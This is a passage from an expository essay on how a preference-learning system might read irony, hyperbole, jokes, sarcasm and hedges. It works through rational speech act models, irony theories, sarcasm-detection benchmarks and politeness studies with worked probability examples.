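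$$P_{S_1}(u \mid s, a, g) \propto P_{L_0}\big(g(s,a) \mid u\big)\, e^{-C(u)}$$

The pragmatic listener doesn't know the topic either, and has to work out the price, the feeling and the topic together:

$$P_{L_1}(s, a \mid u) \propto P(s)\, P(a \mid s) \sum_g P(g)\, P_{S_1}(u \mid s, a, g)$$

Scontras and colleagues explain the model with a coffee that cost $3, $7 or $1,000,000 and a buyer who is either happy or unhappy with the price. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70% of coffees cost $3, almost all the rest cost $7, and one in a million costs $1,000,000. The buyer is unhappy 10% of the time at $3, 60% of the time at $7, and always at $1,000,000. The three topics are equally likely, and all three prices are equally easy to say.

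The first case is a buyer who is annoyed and wants to convey only that. A literal listener would assign a probability of 0.1 to the buyer being annoyed on hearing "$3", 0.6 on hearing "$7" and 1 on hearing "a million dollars". The false price conveys annoyance best, so the buyer says it with probability 1/(0.1 + 0.6 + 1), or 0.59. A buyer who paid $3 or $7 and wants to convey the price never says it, and neither does a buyer who isn't annoyed.

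The pragmatic listener then considers who could have said "a million dollars". Annoyed people who paid $3 make up 7% of buyers (0.7 × 0.1), and annoyed people who paid $7 make up 18% (0.3 × 0.6). Both groups exaggerate at the same rate, so the probability that the coffee cost $7 is 18/25, or 0.72, up from 0.3. The probability that it really cost a million dollars is about two in 100,000. The listener initially gave a one in four chance that the buyer was annoyed, and is now practically certain of it.

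By the same calculation, a listener who hears the true statement "I paid $7" assigns a probability of only 0.49 to the speaker being annoyed, so the false statement is much better evidence of annoyance.

Kao and colleagues tested the model on electric kettles, watches and laptops. To set the model's priors, they asked one group how likely various prices were and another how likely a buyer would be to find each price too high. Then 120 people read remarks such as "It cost 1,000 dollars" and rated what the buyer had probably paid. The model's answers correlated with theirs at 0.97. Both the participants and the model were more likely to interpret $1,000 as an exaggeration for a kettle than for a laptop. In another experiment, participants also saw the true price, and they thought a buyer who exaggerated it was more likely to find it expensive than one who stated it correctly. The model predicted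 these ratings less closely (a correlation of 0.78), though the ratings were also noisier.

### The "amazing" blizzard

An exaggerated price still indicates the speaker's attitude, since a higher price goes with more annoyance. But someone who looks out at a blizzard and says "The weather is amazing" uses a word associated with pleasure. If the model includes only good and bad feelings, it cannot explain why a speaker who hates the blizzard would say this.

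Kao and Goodman (2015), in *Let's talk (ironically) about the weather*, therefore added a second dimension, the strength of the feeling, which psychologists call arousal. "Amazing" and "terrible" are opposites, but both go with strong feelings. The paper's example is "The weather is terrible", said on a beautiful day, and the blizzard example works the same way.

Suppose that people who think the weather is terrible or amazing feel strongly about it, while people who think it is OK are equally likely to be mildly pleased or mildly displeased. The speaker is equally likely to be talking about the weather itself, whether their feeling is good or bad, or how strong it is. A speaker who thinks the blizzard is terrible never says "amazing" on the first two topics. On the third, "amazing" and "terrible" work equally well, so the speaker says "amazing" half the time, which is one time in six over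 all three topics. The table gives the result for each opinion, using invented priors for someone standing at the window.

| Speaker's opinion of the weather | Probability before the remark | Probability of saying "amazing" | Probability after the remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrible | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| OK | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Amazing | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.04 |

The listener reads the remark as ironic, but it had already inferred the speaker's opinion from the snow, and the remark hardly changed that inference. If the listener were on the phone and didn't know the weather, so that each opinion started with a probability of one in three, it would assign "amazing" a probability of 0.72 after hearing the same words.

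Kao and Goodman's data show how much people's interpretation of a remark depends on its context. The researchers gave 59 people nine photographs of weather, each with a remark, and asked what the speaker thought and felt.

| Model | Correlation for opinion | For good or bad feeling | For strength of feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph only, ignoring the remark | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Remark and photograph, good or bad feeling only | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
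| Remark and photograph, with strength of feeling added | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.66 |

A model that ignored the remark predicted the speaker's opinion nearly as well as the full model did. The remark helped more in predicting the speaker's feelings.

Irony about a person's preferences is harder for a preference learner to interpret than irony about the weather. Anyone can check the weather by looking out of the window, but the learner can't directly observe what a colleague thinks of meetings. It has to rely on what it already knows about the colleague, or about people in general, and that may be very little.

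### Treating the figure of speech as a hidden variable

The second repair leaves feelings out. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues add a hidden variable $r$ for the speaker's rhetorical strategy, such as literal speech, irony or hyperbole. Each strategy has a function $f_r$ that gives a number from 0 to 1 for how well an utterance $u$ fits a meaning $m$ in a context $c$. It replaces the basic model's test of whether the words are true:

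$$P_{L_0}(m \mid c, u, r) \propto f_r(c, m, u)\, P(m \mid c)$$

$$P_{S_1}(u \mid m, c, r) \propto P_{L_0}(m \mid c, u, r)^{\alpha}\, P(u \mid c)$$

$$P_{L_1}(m \mid c, u, r) \propto P_{S_1}(u \mid m, c, r)\, P(m \mid c)$$

The listener then averages over the strategies:

$$P_{L_1}(m \mid c, u) = \sum_r P_{L_1}(m \mid c, u, r)\, P(r \mid c, u)$$

In the blizzard example, "amazing" can mean only amazing under the literal function and only terrible under the ironic one. A listener who thinks the remark is 90% likely to be ironic and 10% likely to be literal therefore gives "terrible" a probability of 0.9. This result depends almost entirely on the 90% estimate, which the model takes as an input.

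The two repairs match human judgements about equally well. On the weather remarks, the average gap between each model's probabilities and people's was 0.123 for the strategy model and 0.128 for the model with feelings. On the prices, the gaps were 0.047 and 0.044 respectively. I would not read much into the strategy model's small advantage on the weather, because Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues took the probability of irony from people's own ratings and trained a small neural network on people's interpretations to supply $f_r$.

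They also combined the method with language models, using 50 short scenes. In one, a father comes home to an untidy room and tells his children "I love how clean your room is." In the matching sincere scene, the children have tidied up. A small open model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, gave the right meaning an average probability of 0.48 in the ironic scenes and 0.95 in the sincere ones. When the model first judged whether the speaker was sincere and then interpreted the words accordingly, the figure for ironic scenes rose above 0.8, but the best version's figure for sincere scenes fell to 0.77. The model now overestimated the chance of insincerity, giving it an average probability of 0.45 even when speakers were sincere.

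The best version, which committed to whichever strategy seemed more likely, scored 0.85 over all the scenes, compared with 0.74 for a version that weighted both strategies by their probabilities. This difference is a poor reason for a learner to stop tracking its uncertainty, because the measure rewards overconfidence. Suppose a listener chooses between two readings and is right 70% of the time. Giving the favoured reading a probability of 0.7 scores an average of 0.58 (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Giving it a probability of 1 scores 0.7, even though the listener would then be certain of the wrong reading 30% of the time.

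Here too, context mattered more than reasoning about speakers. When Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues removed the language model's predictions based on the scene before anyone spoke, the pragmatic listener's score fell from 0.84 to 0.51.

### Which repair suits a preference learner?

Kao and colleagues' model gives the learner the attitude it needs, because the model infers the speaker's feeling as well as the meaning. The strategy model outputs only the intended meaning. The feeling is easy to infer from that meaning for "The weather is amazing", but harder in a test scene where a teacher says "This one is really sharp" about a pupil who has just failed an entrance exam. The strategy model can infer that the teacher thinks the pupil isn't clever, but not whether the teacher is frustrated, amused or testing the principal's reaction. These possibilities would suggest quite different things about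 what the teacher cares about.

The drawback of modelling feelings is that someone has to list the possible feelings and topics for each setting. This is manageable for kettles, but Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues left this kind of model out of their language-model test because each scene would have needed its own list. They also prove that any such model of feelings can be rewritten as a strategy model, but not the reverse. A learner in a narrow area, such as shopping, should probably model feelings directly. In open conversation, it may have to identify the strategy first and then infer the speaker's feeling separately.

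Recovering an attitude takes more than good background knowledge. *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since replaced, on the kettle, watch and laptop questions. The models' estimates of ordinary prices correlated with people's at about 0.9, but their interpretations of what buyers said correlated at only 0.37 to 0.53, mostly because they were too literal. They also misjudged the buyers' feelings. Claude was less inclined to infer annoyance from an exaggerated price than from a true one, the opposite of what people do. Adding a worked example of the reasoning to the prompt raised the correlations to between 0.56 and 0.60. Prompts that mentioned only the speaker's goals, or only the usual prices, helped about as much, so the prompts may mainly have led the models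 to use knowledge they already had.

### Do ironic speakers mean the opposite of what they say?

Grice thought that an ironic speaker means the opposite of what they say, and the strategy model's treatment of irony follows him. *Pretence and Echo* (Popa-Wyatt 2014) collects cases that don't fit. A passenger asks a driver who always keeps the tank full, "Do you think we should stop for petrol?" A question has no opposite, yet the passenger is plainly mocking the driver's caution. A customer says that a bank clerk "helpfully shut the door in my face", where only "helpfully" is ironic and the rest is true. Grice himself recognised that meaning the opposite isn't enough for irony. If someone points at a car with a smashed window and says "Look, that car has all its windows intact", the remark is baffling, not ironic. Grice explained this by saying that irony has to express a critical or hostile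 judgement.

Two later theories start from that judgement. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson proposed the echo theory in *Irony and the Use-Mention Distinction* (1981). An ironic speaker, on this theory, echoes a thought that someone else has had or might have, or a general hope or norm, to show how wrong or ridiculous it is. Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig set out the pretence theory in *On the pretense theory of irony*. On their theory, the speaker pretends to be a foolish person talking to an audience that doesn't know any better, and expects the real audience to see through the act.

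A learner that interprets irony by reversing the sentence can get the speaker's values wrong. Sperber and Wilson (1998), in *Irony and relevance*, discuss a mother who looks at her child's filthy room and says "I love children who keep their rooms clean." The learner would record that she dislikes tidy children, but she means what she says. Sperber and Wilson think she is mocking the idea that this was a fitting moment to say it, as it would have been if the room were clean.

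Ironic praise often names what the speaker values. Someone who tells a latecomer "You're so punctual!" says something false about the latecomer but also shows that they themselves care about punctuality. Sperber and Wilson use their theory to explain why people blame by seeming to praise much more often than they praise by seeming to blame. Everyone is supposed to be on time, so a speaker can always echo that norm. But "John was certainly knocked out early", said of a tennis player who has reached the semi-final, works as irony only if somebody expected or wanted him to lose. A learner should therefore ask which part of an ironic remark the speaker rejects. The speaker of "You're so punctual!" rejects the claim about the latecomer but still values punctuality, while the speaker of an ironic "I love early meetings" rejects the claim to love them.

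Ironic blame can be affectionate. In another of their examples, a woman learns that her husband has fiddled his travel expenses to buy her a present, and says "You're so naughty." She echoes a criticism that other people could fairly make, while showing that she doesn't share it. I'd hesitate to infer much from the remark about her views on fraud in general, but it is decent evidence that she likes the present.

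The echo and pretence theories are so similar that some people have thought them indistinguishable, as Wilson (2006) reports in *The pragmatics of verbal irony*. Popa-Wyatt combines them, with the speaker pretending to hold one view, often a caricature, in order to echo another that somebody holds or might hold. On either theory, the speaker scorns a way of thinking, and any dislike of the meeting or the weather is a further inference. The echo theory also makes a prediction that a learner can use. Jorgensen, Miller and Sperber (1984) point out in *Test of the Mention Theory of Irony* that it requires something earlier for the speaker to echo, while the opposite-meaning theory doesn't. If a manager has just sent round a cheerful message about the benefits of early starts, a colleague's enthusiasm for them is more likely to be ironic.

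Neither kind of model handles half-irony well. When Alice tells Humpty Dumpty that he seems very clever at explaining words, Sperber and Wilson read her remark as a mixture of awe, bafflement and slight irony. The strategy model could give irony a probability of 0.5 here, but that would mean the listener can't tell whether Alice is being ironic, when in fact she is being slightly ironic. Kao and Goodman also accept that their model leaves out what the echo and pretence theories describe.

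### What does a joke show?

A retired villager might joke that he'd kill for a quiet weekend. The joke works because he and his listeners know that nothing ever happens in the village. It shows that he finds this funny enough to mention, but he isn't reporting a wish and may not be mocking anyone. He might be bored, or he might be content and enjoy sounding like a harassed executive.

The assumptions behind a joke are often better evidence than its literal meaning. Suppose someone planning an office party says "Dave's bringing the cake, so we'd better order some biscuits." This reveals little about the speaker's taste in biscuits, but the joke only works if Dave is unreliable, or at least has that reputation, and the speaker evidently expects the others to know it. The speaker doesn't have to believe it, though. Similarly, someone who tells a joke about stingy Scots has to know the stereotype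 and expect the audience to know it, but doesn't have to think that Scots are stingy.

People also joke to say something they mean while keeping the option of denying it. *The Logic of Indirect Speech* (Steven Pinker, Martin Nowak and James Lee, 2008) analyses this kind of option. A driver stopped for speeding can pay the fine, offer a bribe openly, or hint at one by wondering aloud whether the matter could be settled on the spot. A hint works as well as an open offer if the officer is corrupt, and if the officer is honest it probably leads only to the fine, whereas an open offer may lead to an arrest. Hinting can therefore be the best choice when the driver doesn't know which kind of officer it is.

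A joke can also let someone make a request they can later deny. An employee who says "You could always just give me Dave's salary, ha ha" raises the subject of pay at little risk, because the employee can treat the remark as a request if the manager looks interested and as a joke if the manager frowns. The remark is still some evidence that the employee wants a raise, since employees who want one have a reason to make this joke that contented ones lack. That reason is strongest where asking openly would be risky, so a joke about pay may be better evidence in an office where nobody dares to discuss pay than in one where everybody does.

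### Disparaging jokes

The hardest cases are jokes at the expense of a group. In *More Than "Just a Joke"* (2008), the psychologist Thomas Ford and colleagues had men read sexist jokes, neutral jokes or sexist statements that were not jokes. Men who had scored high on a measure of hostility towards women were willing to donate less to a women's organisation after the sexist jokes than after the other material. Men with low scores showed no such difference. Ford and colleagues concluded that the jokes made prejudiced men feel freer to act on attitudes they already had.

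That result concerns people who hear such jokes, and doesn't settle how many of the people who tell them are prejudiced. The jokes would be no evidence about the teller only if prejudiced people were no more likely than anyone else to tell them (a likelihood ratio of 1), which is hard to believe. But that doesn't justify taking the teller at their word. Suppose one person in ten holds a certain prejudice, and that in a given month 10% of those people tell a joke that relies on it, compared with 2% of everyone else (invented figures). The likelihood ratio is then 5, which raises the probability that the teller is prejudiced from 0.10 to 0.36. The joke is respectable evidence of prejudice, but most people who tell it don't hold the prejudice.

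The ratio also depends on who is listening. A professional comedian performing for a paying audience needs material whatever their own beliefs, so the ratio is probably not far above 1. Someone who tells the joke to a colleague from the group in question, and carries on after the colleague has stopped smiling, gives much stronger evidence, though it may be evidence of indifference to the colleague's feelings as much as of prejudice.

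## How reliably can people and machines tell that a speaker is not serious?

People have to notice that a remark is ironic before they can work out what it shows about the speaker's values, and in writing they often miss the irony. Justin Kruger and colleagues tested this in *Egocentrism over e-mail* (2005) by having people send each other statements, some serious and some sarcastic. Writers expected their readers to identify the tone 78% of the time, but readers did so only 56% of the time, barely better than guessing. People who spoke the statements aloud were about as confident as the writers, and their listeners were right about three-quarters of the time.

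Kruger and colleagues attribute the writers' overconfidence to egocentrism. Someone typing a sarcastic sentence hears the tone in their head and finds it hard to imagine reading the words without it. A writer who thinks the sarcasm is obvious has little reason to add a winking face, so a missing signal is poor evidence of sincerity. Writing to a friend may not help. Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues argue in *The closeness-communication bias* (2010) that closeness can make people overestimate how well they communicate.

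### Checking readers against writers

To find out how often readers are right, researchers need to know what the writer meant. For *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) asked Twitter users for one sarcastic tweet and three non-sarcastic ones they had already posted. The users also explained the sarcasm and rewrote the tweet without it. After quality checks, 4,484 tweets remained, 777 of them sarcastic. One of the sarcastic tweets thanked an author for being "so entertaining" at a book signing. The user explained that the author had publicly accused them of lying about having to travel to Singapore straight afterwards. A reader who wasn't there would have little chance of spotting the sarcasm.

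Outside annotators then judged 459 of the tweets, three people to a tweet, with the majority deciding.

| | Annotators judged it sarcastic | Annotators judged it not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Writer meant it sarcastically | 61 | 26 |
| Writer did not | 50 | 322 |

Two figures summarise this result. Precision is the share of flagged tweets that really were sarcastic, 61 out of 111, or 0.550. Recall is the share of sarcastic tweets that the annotators flagged, 61 out of 87, or 0.701. The F-score combines them:

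$$F = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.550 \times 0.701}{0.550 + 0.701} \approx 0.616$$

A perfect reader scores 1. The score is low if annotators either miss many sarcastic texts or wrongly flag many others, so they can't do well by flagging only the most blatant cases. These annotators also disagreed with each other a good deal (kappas of 0.36 to 0.39), even though Oprea and Magdy had chosen people of the same gender and from the same country to reduce differences in how they understood sarcasm.

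The F-score leaves out the 322 tweets that annotators correctly left unflagged, so a likelihood ratio is more useful for a preference learner. The annotators flagged 70% of the sarcastic tweets and 13% of the others, which gives a "sarcastic" label a likelihood ratio of about 5.2. That is decent evidence but far from proof.

### Intended and perceived sarcasm

Oprea and Magdy call sarcasm "intended" if the writer meant it and "perceived" if the audience takes it that way. These can differ when readers lack the background, as with the book signing, or have different habits of speech from the writer. They describe earlier work in which Indian and American annotators disagreed with each other about American texts more than annotators of the same nationality did. They also re-examined an older collection of tweets, many of which the writers had tagged with labels such as #sarcasm. Annotators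 who saw the tweets without the tags judged 58% of the tagged ones not sarcastic. A few of those writers may have been discussing sarcasm, as in "#sarcasm annoys me!", but that is unlikely to explain most of the mismatches.

A preference learner needs data on whether the speaker intended to be serious. If a nurse writes that she loves working on Christmas Day and means it, she likes working that day, no matter how many readers think she is joking. A program trained on readers' judgments learns to predict those judgments. This is useful for other purposes, such as judging whether a post will offend people, but the program would repeat the readers' mistake about the nurse.

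### Why earlier detectors did worse on writers' labels

Researchers trained most early sarcasm detectors on annotators' judgments or on hashtags. *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* (Jang and Frassinelli, 2024) reports that the F-scores of leading detectors of this kind fell from 0.75 to 0.33 when tested on writers' own labels. In Oprea and Magdy's tests, the best detector scored only 0.364 on the new tweets, compared with scores as high as 0.874 on older datasets.

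Part of that fall in F-score comes from the smaller share of sarcastic tweets. In a dataset that is half sarcastic, a program that flags everything has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F-score of 0.67. Fewer than one in five of Oprea and Magdy's tweets were sarcastic, so the same program would score about 0.3 there. The highest-scoring detector, at 0.364, did little better than that. Its flags had a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, meaning that it was about 1.3 times as likely to flag a sarcastic tweet as a non-sarcastic one. Another detector had a lower F-score, 0.318, but would have been more useful to a learner because it flagged fewer tweets and its flags had a ratio of about 2.6.

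Jang and Frassinelli's own data help separate the effect of the labels from that of other factors. They asked people to imagine situations involving someone called Steve and type a reply. In one, Steve gives you a watering can for your birthday although you don't own a plant. One participant replied, "Maybe I will use it as an outside shower." The participants rated how sarcastic their own replies were, and other people rated the same replies. Detectors trained and tested on the other people's ratings scored 0.03 to 0.05 higher than those trained and tested on the writers' ratings. Intended sarcasm was therefore harder to detect, but the difference was much smaller than the fall from 0.75 to 0.33.

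How well a program detects sarcasm also depends on the kind of sarcasm. A detector called BERT, trained on posts from debate sites, scored 0.77 on other posts from those sites. It scored only 0.39 to 0.46 on television dialogue, tweets and the replies to Steve, below the roughly 0.5 that a coin toss would have scored. Jang and Frassinelli found that sarcasm on the debate sites was angry and full of insults, while the tweets were often self-deprecating and the replies to Steve were friendly mockery, so a detector that had learned to look for anger would miss the friendlier jokes.

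### How well do language models do?

Large language models don't need special training for each kind of sarcasm, but at first they were no better at detecting it than smaller models trained for the task. *SarcasmBench* (2024) compared eleven large models with these smaller ones and found that the smaller ones did better. GPT-4 was the best of the eleven large models.

Researchers who want sarcasm labels from the writers themselves usually turn to Reddit, where people add "/s" to mark a comment as sarcastic. *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance* (2025) tested GPT models and Llama-2 on political comments, half of them sarcastic. Among the models given no examples to learn from, a 2023 version of GPT-4 did best, with an accuracy of about 0.70 and an F-score of about 0.75. Nearly all the older, simpler detectors it was compared with had done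 better.

*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) used Reddit data in a harder format. A model saw three posts, each with a reply, and had to judge all three replies correctly to earn a point. The table's last column gives the accuracy on a single reply that would produce each score if mistakes on the three were independent and equally likely.

| Model | All three correct | Implied accuracy per reply |
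|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37.5% | 72% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 28.5% | 66% |
| o3-mini (high) | 24.0% | 62% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 50% |

All of these models are out of date, and their successors may well do better. The scores also somewhat understate the models' ability, because Kazemi and colleagues deliberately made their tasks harder until two reference models failed often enough. The "/s" label is imperfect too, since many sarcastic comments don't carry it. Similarly, none of the sarcastic tweets that Oprea and Magdy collected had a sarcasm hashtag.

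More reasoning does not obviously help. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before answering, did worse than GPT-4o here, although o3-mini was far ahead of GPT-4o on arithmetic and planning. Part of the problem is that the models saw the post and the reply but had no profile of the person replying. Without that information, more reasoning cannot establish whether a stranger who praises a politician is a supporter.

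Information about the speaker can help a great deal. In *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) trained a program to guess whether a tweet carried a sarcasm tag, using only the writer's earlier tweets. It reached an F-score of 0.922, compared with 0.863 for a detector that used the tweet itself. On a smaller set of tweets labelled by annotators, programs of this kind reached 0.546 at most. When Oprea and Magdy relabelled that set by the writers' tags, the best score rose to 0.827. The comparison is rough, because 58% of those tweets had tags and annotators had judged only 27% sarcastic, which affects the F-scores. Still, it makes sense that a writer's habits would predict what the writer means better than they predict how strangers interpret it.

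Some newer systems score higher, but against labels given by people other than the writer. *RAM-SD* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used several copies of GPT-4o to examine each text from different angles, such as its rhetoric and the facts it assumes. This raised the average F-score on four standard datasets from 67.75 for GPT-4o alone to 77.74 (out of 100, averaged over the sarcastic and sincere classes). A similar system, *SEVADE* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), reached 77.90 and beat GPT-5 working alone. Both systems predict readers' judgments better, but the improvement may be smaller for inferring what the writer meant.

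### Most flagged statements may be sincere

When sarcasm is rare, even a good detector can be wrong about most of the statements it flags. Suppose that 5% of statements are sarcastic, and that a detector catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of the sincere ones. Out of 1,000 statements, it would flag 40 of the 50 sarcastic ones and 95 of the 950 sincere ones. Only 40 of the 135 flagged statements, about 30%, would be sarcastic. A learner that discarded every flagged statement would lose 95 sincere ones to remove 40 sarcastic ones.

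The detector flags 80% of sarcastic utterances and 10% of sincere ones, so its likelihood ratio is 8 wherever someone uses it. The probability that a flagged utterance is sarcastic also depends on how common sarcasm is in that setting.

| Share of statements that are sarcastic | Share of flagged statements that are sarcastic |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7% |
| 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 89% |

Jang and Frassinelli cite earlier estimates that 8% to 12% of what people say is sarcastic. The rate must be much lower on order forms and higher among some groups of friends. Many test datasets, including the one in the last row, are half sarcastic, so precision measured on them is far higher than it would be in ordinary use.

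If sarcasm is rare, wrongly flagging even a small share of sincere statements makes many of the flags wrong. *Sarc7* (Gao, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tested models on television dialogue that other people had labelled. When prompted to reason step by step, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly left 91% of the non-sarcastic lines unflagged. The figure fell to 66% with a prompt to compare the emotions in the line and in the scene, although this prompt helped the model tell most types of sarcasm apart. If 5% of lines were sarcastic and the model caught every one, 37% of its flags would be right with the first prompt and 14% with the second. Human annotators correctly left 95% of the non-sarcastic lines unflagged, so about half of their flags would be right on the same assumptions.

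Some of these errors are debatable. In one scene, a man suspects his friend is lying about a dog being out for a walk and asks whether it went down "Liars' Lane". The official label is "not sarcastic", but every model called the exchange sarcastic, and many viewers would probably agree.

### Which sincere statements would a learner lose?

The statements that a detector wrongly flags are not a random sample. Inoshita and Mizuno (2025), in *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents*, set out in a formula the idea that many detectors rely on. Let $M(u)$ be how positive or negative the words of an utterance are, taken literally, and let $E(C(u))$ be how people would normally feel about the situation $C(u)$ that it seems to describe. The utterance counts as sarcastic if the two have opposite signs:

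$$\operatorname{sgn}\big(M(u)\big) \neq \operatorname{sgn}\big(E(C(u))\big)$$

"I love early meetings" meets this condition whether or not the speaker means it, because the words are positive and most people dislike early meetings. So does the nurse's remark about Christmas Day. Inoshita and Mizuno's system adds a separate score for whether the speaker intends sarcasm, but it has to estimate this intent from the text and a guess at the situation. A learner that discarded everything such a detector flagged would tend to lose sincere statements from people with unusual tastes, whose preferences are the hardest to guess without them.

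### Using a probability instead of a label

A learner does better to keep the flagged statements and attach a probability to each. Suppose that every statement in the 5% example is praise, and that the sarcastic speakers dislike what they praise, although sarcasm doesn't always reverse the meaning. About 70% of the flagged speakers then like what they praise. A learner that reverses flagged statements gets those people wrong, and one that discards flagged statements learns nothing from them. A learner that uses the probability records a 0.7 chance that the speaker likes the thing, and can revise it when the speaker says or does something else.

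Several systems, including Inoshita and Mizuno's, already estimate a probability of sarcasm. Zhou and colleagues' system does too, but then converts the probability to a yes or no with a cutoff of 0.5. *Seeing Sarcasm Through Different Eyes* (2025) gives another reason to keep the probability. It tested twelve models on 2,409 posts that combined images and text, and found that the same model could classify a post differently when the prompt was reworded. When the models could also answer "neutral", they often did.

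The number has to be the probability that the writer was being sarcastic, though, not the share of readers who would think so. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition on data that people disagree about, included the replies to Steve, rated for sarcasm from 1 to 6 by both their writers and readers. One entrant, *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), asked a model to predict the distribution of annotators' ratings. If the model predicts that 70% of readers will find a reply sarcastic, it doesn't follow that there is a 70% probability the writer meant it that way, because many readers might misread the reply in the same way.

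A learner also has to correct for how common sarcasm was in the detector's training data. If half of that data was sarcastic, an output of 0.8 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 4. Where only 5% of statements are sarcastic, the odds of sarcasm are then 4 to 19, a probability of about 0.17. The learner can make the same correction for individual speakers. For an output of 0.8, the probability is about 0.67 if the speaker is a colleague who is sarcastic a third of the time, and about 0.04 if the colleague is sarcastic once in a hundred remarks.

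## What do hedges and polite formulas hide?

Someone booking travel for a team asks a colleague how they would like to get to Edinburgh, and the colleague answers, "I'd sort of prefer the train." The colleague probably does prefer the train, but it's unclear how much. The preference may be weak enough that they would happily fly to save £20, in which case the booker should buy whichever ticket is cheaper. The colleague may be unsure what they prefer, perhaps because they don't know how long the train takes, and need to see a timetable. Or they may hate flying and be putting a strong preference politely, in which case they should get the train at almost any price.

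"Sort of" is a hedge, a word or phrase that weakens a commitment. In *Hedges* (1973), the linguist George Lakoff used the term more broadly, for "words whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy", including "very" and "technically". Lakoff held that a sentence can be true to a degree. He roughly estimated that in America at the time, a man of 5'7" was tall to degree 0.3, and a man of 5'11" to degree 0.8. "Sort of tall" fits men of middling height better than "tall" does, but its truth drops sharply for very tall men. Similarly, it is false that a robin is sort of a bird, but more or less true that a penguin is.

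If "sort of prefer" works in the same way, a colleague who hates flying has said something close to false, and a literal listener would conclude that the preference isn't strong. Lakoff's account also leaves little room for "sort of" to express doubt about one's own preference. "I guess I'd prefer the train" expresses such doubt more naturally, because it weakens the speaker's claim to know the preference rather than the preference. But people probably don't choose between "sort of" and "I guess" very carefully, so the choice of hedge is only a clue to what they mean.

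### Hedging to a friend and hedging to a boss

Brown and Levinson's *Politeness* (1987) gave the best-known account of why people would understate what they want. Its central idea is face, a person's public self-image. Requests and criticisms threaten face, so speakers choose how openly to make them. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a study of language-model agents, summarises the four options, and the table illustrates them with the train example.

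| Strategy | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bald on-record | Speaks directly | "Book me on the train." |
| Positive politeness | Affirms the listener | "You always find great fares. Could you get me on the train?" |
| Negative politeness | Plays down the imposition | "I'd sort of prefer the train, if that's no trouble." |
| Off-record | Hints | "I've never got on with airports." |

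Miller and Ott explain in *Politeness and Etiquette Modeling* that the threat to face depends on the listener's power over the speaker, the social distance between them and the size of the imposition. A hedge therefore depends on who is listening as well as what the speaker wants.

Suppose that the colleague's preference is either strong or weak, with a probability of 0.4 that it is strong. Among friends, people hedge a strong preference with probability 0.1 and a weak one with probability 0.6. When they speak to their boss, the figures are 0.7 and 0.8. (All of these are invented.) After "I'd sort of prefer the train", a friend should calculate

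$$P(\text{strong} \mid \text{hedge}) = \frac{0.4 \times 0.1}{0.4 \times 0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.6} = 0.10$$

The table gives the results for both listeners, and for the same sentence without "sort of".

| Listener | Probability of a strong preference before | After the hedged sentence | After the plain sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Boss | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

A friend can learn a good deal about the speaker's preference from the hedge, while a boss can learn almost nothing. A program that learned about hedging from chats between friends would put the probability of a strong preference at 0.10 when reading messages to managers, when it should be 0.37. A chatbot has a further problem, because some users address it like a friend and others like an official. If both are equally likely, the probability of a strong preference after the hedge is 0.28.

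### How much do "kind of" and "quite" weaken a statement?

Listeners seem to take the speaker's reasons for hedging into account. In *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication* (Machino, Hofer and colleagues, 2025), 49 British and American participants read remarks such as "You've been very helpful" and rated how helpful the speaker had found the other person. "Slightly" and "kind of" weakened positive words more than negative ones. A natural explanation is that politeness gives people a reason to call a very boring talk "kind of boring", but little reason to call someone "kind of helpful" unless the help fell short. *On the Function of Hedging Devices in Negatively Polite Discourse* (Wilamová, 2005) also connects hedges with refusal, disagreement and criticism. A learner should therefore discount hedged enthusiasm more heavily than hedged complaints.

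The same words also differ in strength between countries. British participants took "quite" as milder than Americans did, but only with negative words, such as "difficult" or "concerned". If a British manager writes that they are "quite concerned" about a deadline, an American reader may think the manager is more worried than a British reader would.

The difference over "quite" could come from manners or from the word's meaning. To test this, Machino and colleagues moved the descriptions from the characters' speech to a narrator, who has no one to be polite to. The difference remained. Their statistical model also fitted the ratings better when "quite" could have a different literal meaning in each country, but not when the countries could differ only in how much weight they gave to politeness. In this case, a learner needs to know the speaker's dialect more than their manners.

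### Being honest, being kind and seeming to be both

Feedback on someone's work is harder to interpret, because the speaker may be softening an opinion that the listener badly wants to know. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, extended the rational speech act model to cover such cases. In their running example, Bob has recited a poem and asks Ann how it was. Ann would give it $s$ hearts, from none to three. She chooses words $w$ by weighing three goals against the effort of a longer sentence, $C(w)$:

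$$U(w; s) = \omega_{\text{inf}} \ln P_{L_1}(s \mid w) + \omega_{\text{soc}}\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s) \mid w\big] + \omega_{\text{pres}} \ln P_{L_1}(\phi \mid w) - C(w)$$

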